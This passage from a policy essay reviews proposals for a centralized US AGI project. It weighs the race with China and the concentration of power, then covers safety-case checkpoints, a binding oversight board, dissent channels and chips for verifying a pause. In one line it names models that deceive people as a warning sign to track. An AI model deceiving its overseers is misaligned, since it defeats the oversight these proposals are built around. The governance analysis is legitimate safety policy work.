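The government could also pay for research that companies neglect. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for public funding of alternatives to the transformer, partly so that China can't surprise the United States by succeeding with another method. They also want public funding for safety research and for data on how experts solve real problems. This is a good reason for public funding but a poor one for centralization, because the government can fund neglected research without taking over the companies. Canada, for example, helped sustain neural network research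 through CIFAR without taking over any laboratories.

### Forethought on one project or several

Forethought compares one Western project with several on how much they would race, how well they could protect their work, and how much power they would concentrate.

Centralization would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can also race, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competitors also sometimes push each other toward better behavior by publishing safety research or examining each other's systems. Centralization could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause near the end of the race. But China might centralize in response, and bureaucracy or a loss of innovation could slow the American project.

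It is unclear whether a single national project would be more secure than several smaller ones. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but foreign spies would try harder to get into it. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the smaller projects combined.

Forethought opposes a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have little commercial reason to share its best systems, and it would work so closely with the government that neither could easily check the other. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control. Rules could require the project to sell access and accept outside scrutiny, but a government can repeal a rule more easily than a company can ignore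 its competitors.

The note calls it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad. It adds that this guess could be wrong if nobody can secure several projects at once, if regulation fails to slow the companies, or if China is unable to speed up. The guess also depends on putting the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project, if it were more likely to stop.

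Forethought mentions that reduced innovation might slow the United States down, but doesn't consider lock-in, the risk that the whole country could get stuck with the wrong kind of system. Adding that risk strengthens the case against a single project, but less than it might seem, because merging four companies that all build transformers removes fewer real alternatives than merging four that take different approaches. The larger loss is that nobody could later break away and try something else.

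The note also sketches two compromises. In one, a central project does only safety testing and pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, and then shares models nearly as good as its best with companies, which adapt and sell them. In the other, several developers keep building models, but a central body must approve the training of any much more capable model. The second is better for avoiding lock-in, because under the first every company would start from the same model and inherit its faults.

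### Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized AGI project less dangerous if the government creates one, but takes no position on whether it should. Several of her answers would also make the project easier to redirect.

Most importantly, she wants its leaders to remain free to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence suggests that nobody can do it safely. The project would track warning signs, such as models that deceive people, and check whether the remedies still work as models grow. A separate office would estimate China's progress, so that the people building AGI couldn't exaggerate it to justify going faster. That office would also plan for an American pause, including how to tell China and open negotiations.

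An agreement to stop would require a way to catch cheating, so she proposes a team to develop one, perhaps by designing chips that block forbidden calculations. She cites one estimate that good prototypes would take about 18 months, but the RAND Corporation expects such technology to take several years to develop and deploy. A government that began this work only when it wanted to stop would therefore have little to offer. Secrecy is a fairly small problem for this team because it could work outside the secure part of the project, even with foreign scientists. The office that watches China would face a much larger problem from political pressure, since it would report to a president who had promised to win the race, and the public probably couldn't read its reports.

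Her plan gives each line of safety research its own team, since nobody knows which will work. Teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This resembles Nelson's parallel paths, but it covers only ways of controlling the AI, and all the teams could be working on the same kind of AI. If that kind could not be made safe, they would all fail. Secrecy could also stop the teams from learning from one another, which is a reason to keep the regular meetings she recommends. Managers in a hurry could decide very early that one direction looked promising. Guaranteeing a second approach a share of the computing power until an agreed test would make that harder.

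She also wants formal checkpoints before and after pre-training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. Nuclear regulators, for instance, expect designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Work would stop unless a supermajority of the project's board approved.

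This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for a system far more advanced than today's, so obeying the rule would probably mean pausing. A government in a race would be tempted to accept a weaker case, and outside experts couldn't point out its weaknesses if the evidence was secret.

The checkpoints would also do little to keep the project from pursuing a dead end, because a harmless system that was never going to become AGI could pass all of them. The project would need a separate review of whether its approach was making the expected progress and how it compared with the alternatives. Squires's two-year rule at DARPA partly served this purpose.

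The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it the power to block training runs and some uses of a finished model. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. The Energy Department can reject the safety board's advice, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board's decisions to be binding. Her board would have the same access to people, data centers and information as contractors on the site. This would solve most of the secrecy problem for its members, but not for anyone trying to judge whether they were doing a good job.

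Finding those members could be hard if the project had already hired most of the experts. She suggests looking in independent safety organizations such as METR, which tests advanced models. She also concedes that a board limited to technical safety might accept more risk because it feared falling behind. A law can protect the board from the project's managers, but it offers much less protection if the president and Congress agree that the race comes first. Congress does not always support people who warn of danger. Weinberg lost his post at Oak Ridge after a powerful congressman turned against his warnings.

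She proposes a dissent channel for employees like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people, ideally outside the employee's chain of command, would have to resolve the objection, not just record it. The employee could stay anonymous by using a representative, and could appeal. She would also let any member of the technical staff briefly halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, partly to prevent sabotage.

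Legal protection for dissent is weak. The government's Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers dissent channels. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is or when it might happen. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

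Even with better laws, an employee might not stay anonymous in a core group of a few hundred people, where colleagues could guess who had made a specialized technical objection. The employee also couldn't take a classified complaint to a newspaper or a rival laboratory. Leaders can learn about a problem they missed through a dissent channel, but the channel does little when they already know about the problem and have decided to proceed.

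### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied democracies. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but he considers a national project more secure and the partnership the least likely of the three to happen. The rankings are his own judgments, and he presents them as a contribution to the debate rather than its conclusion.

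The partners would start with a pilot. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one computing center and train one leading model. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger center. Later, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership for a time. Private developers could join the partnership, train smaller models, or build on the partnership's models, but most of the largest training runs would take place within the partnership.

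Funding in stages gives the allies regular chances to leave, and some of them would be hard to replace. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. This gives the allies something like the power of the European neuroscientists whose boycott helped change the Human Brain Project. Their power is limited because Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, and because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense.

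He acknowledges that the partnership could encourage "a one-size-fits-all approach to pre-training", but his plan makes that more likely than he suggests. It assumes that models will keep improving as developers use more computing power, and he says the case for the partnership would be much weaker if they didn't. A method that needed far fewer chips would therefore remove much of the reason for the partnership, and the partnership would control many of the chips needed to test it. Training a good model in the pilot would show that the chosen approach worked, but not whether another would have worked better.

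### Manhattan or Apollo?

Chessen and Martell think a national AGI program should be modeled on Apollo, not the Manhattan Project. Each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with one use in mind, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology found many uses. They fear that a secret AGI program would lose public trust, as nuclear power did even though they count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years. Secrecy might also fail, because knowledge of transformers has been spreading around the world since 2017.

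Apollo's openness is worth copying because it would let outsiders find mistakes that an AGI project's own staff had missed or preferred not to mention. Apollo is a weaker model for keeping several approaches alive, since it had one destination and a deadline. The Manhattan Project was secret, but it kept several routes to the bomb open. A government could easily combine the Manhattan Project's secrecy with Apollo's single destination.

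Tegmark objects to the goal of building AGI. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for particular jobs in science, health care and defense instead. Pursuing several approaches in parallel would not reassure him, since a program that was better at finding a way to AGI would only reach the danger sooner.

Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful, the warning against letting one person make enormous decisions. The heads of AI companies decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But an American president can also order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, which makes most Americans uncomfortable.

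This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants a government chain of command precisely so that no company chief executive has such power. To restrain the president, he relies on courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. Those checks might prevent a coup, but they are much less suited to a case where everyone acts legally and in good faith and the project is still building the wrong system.
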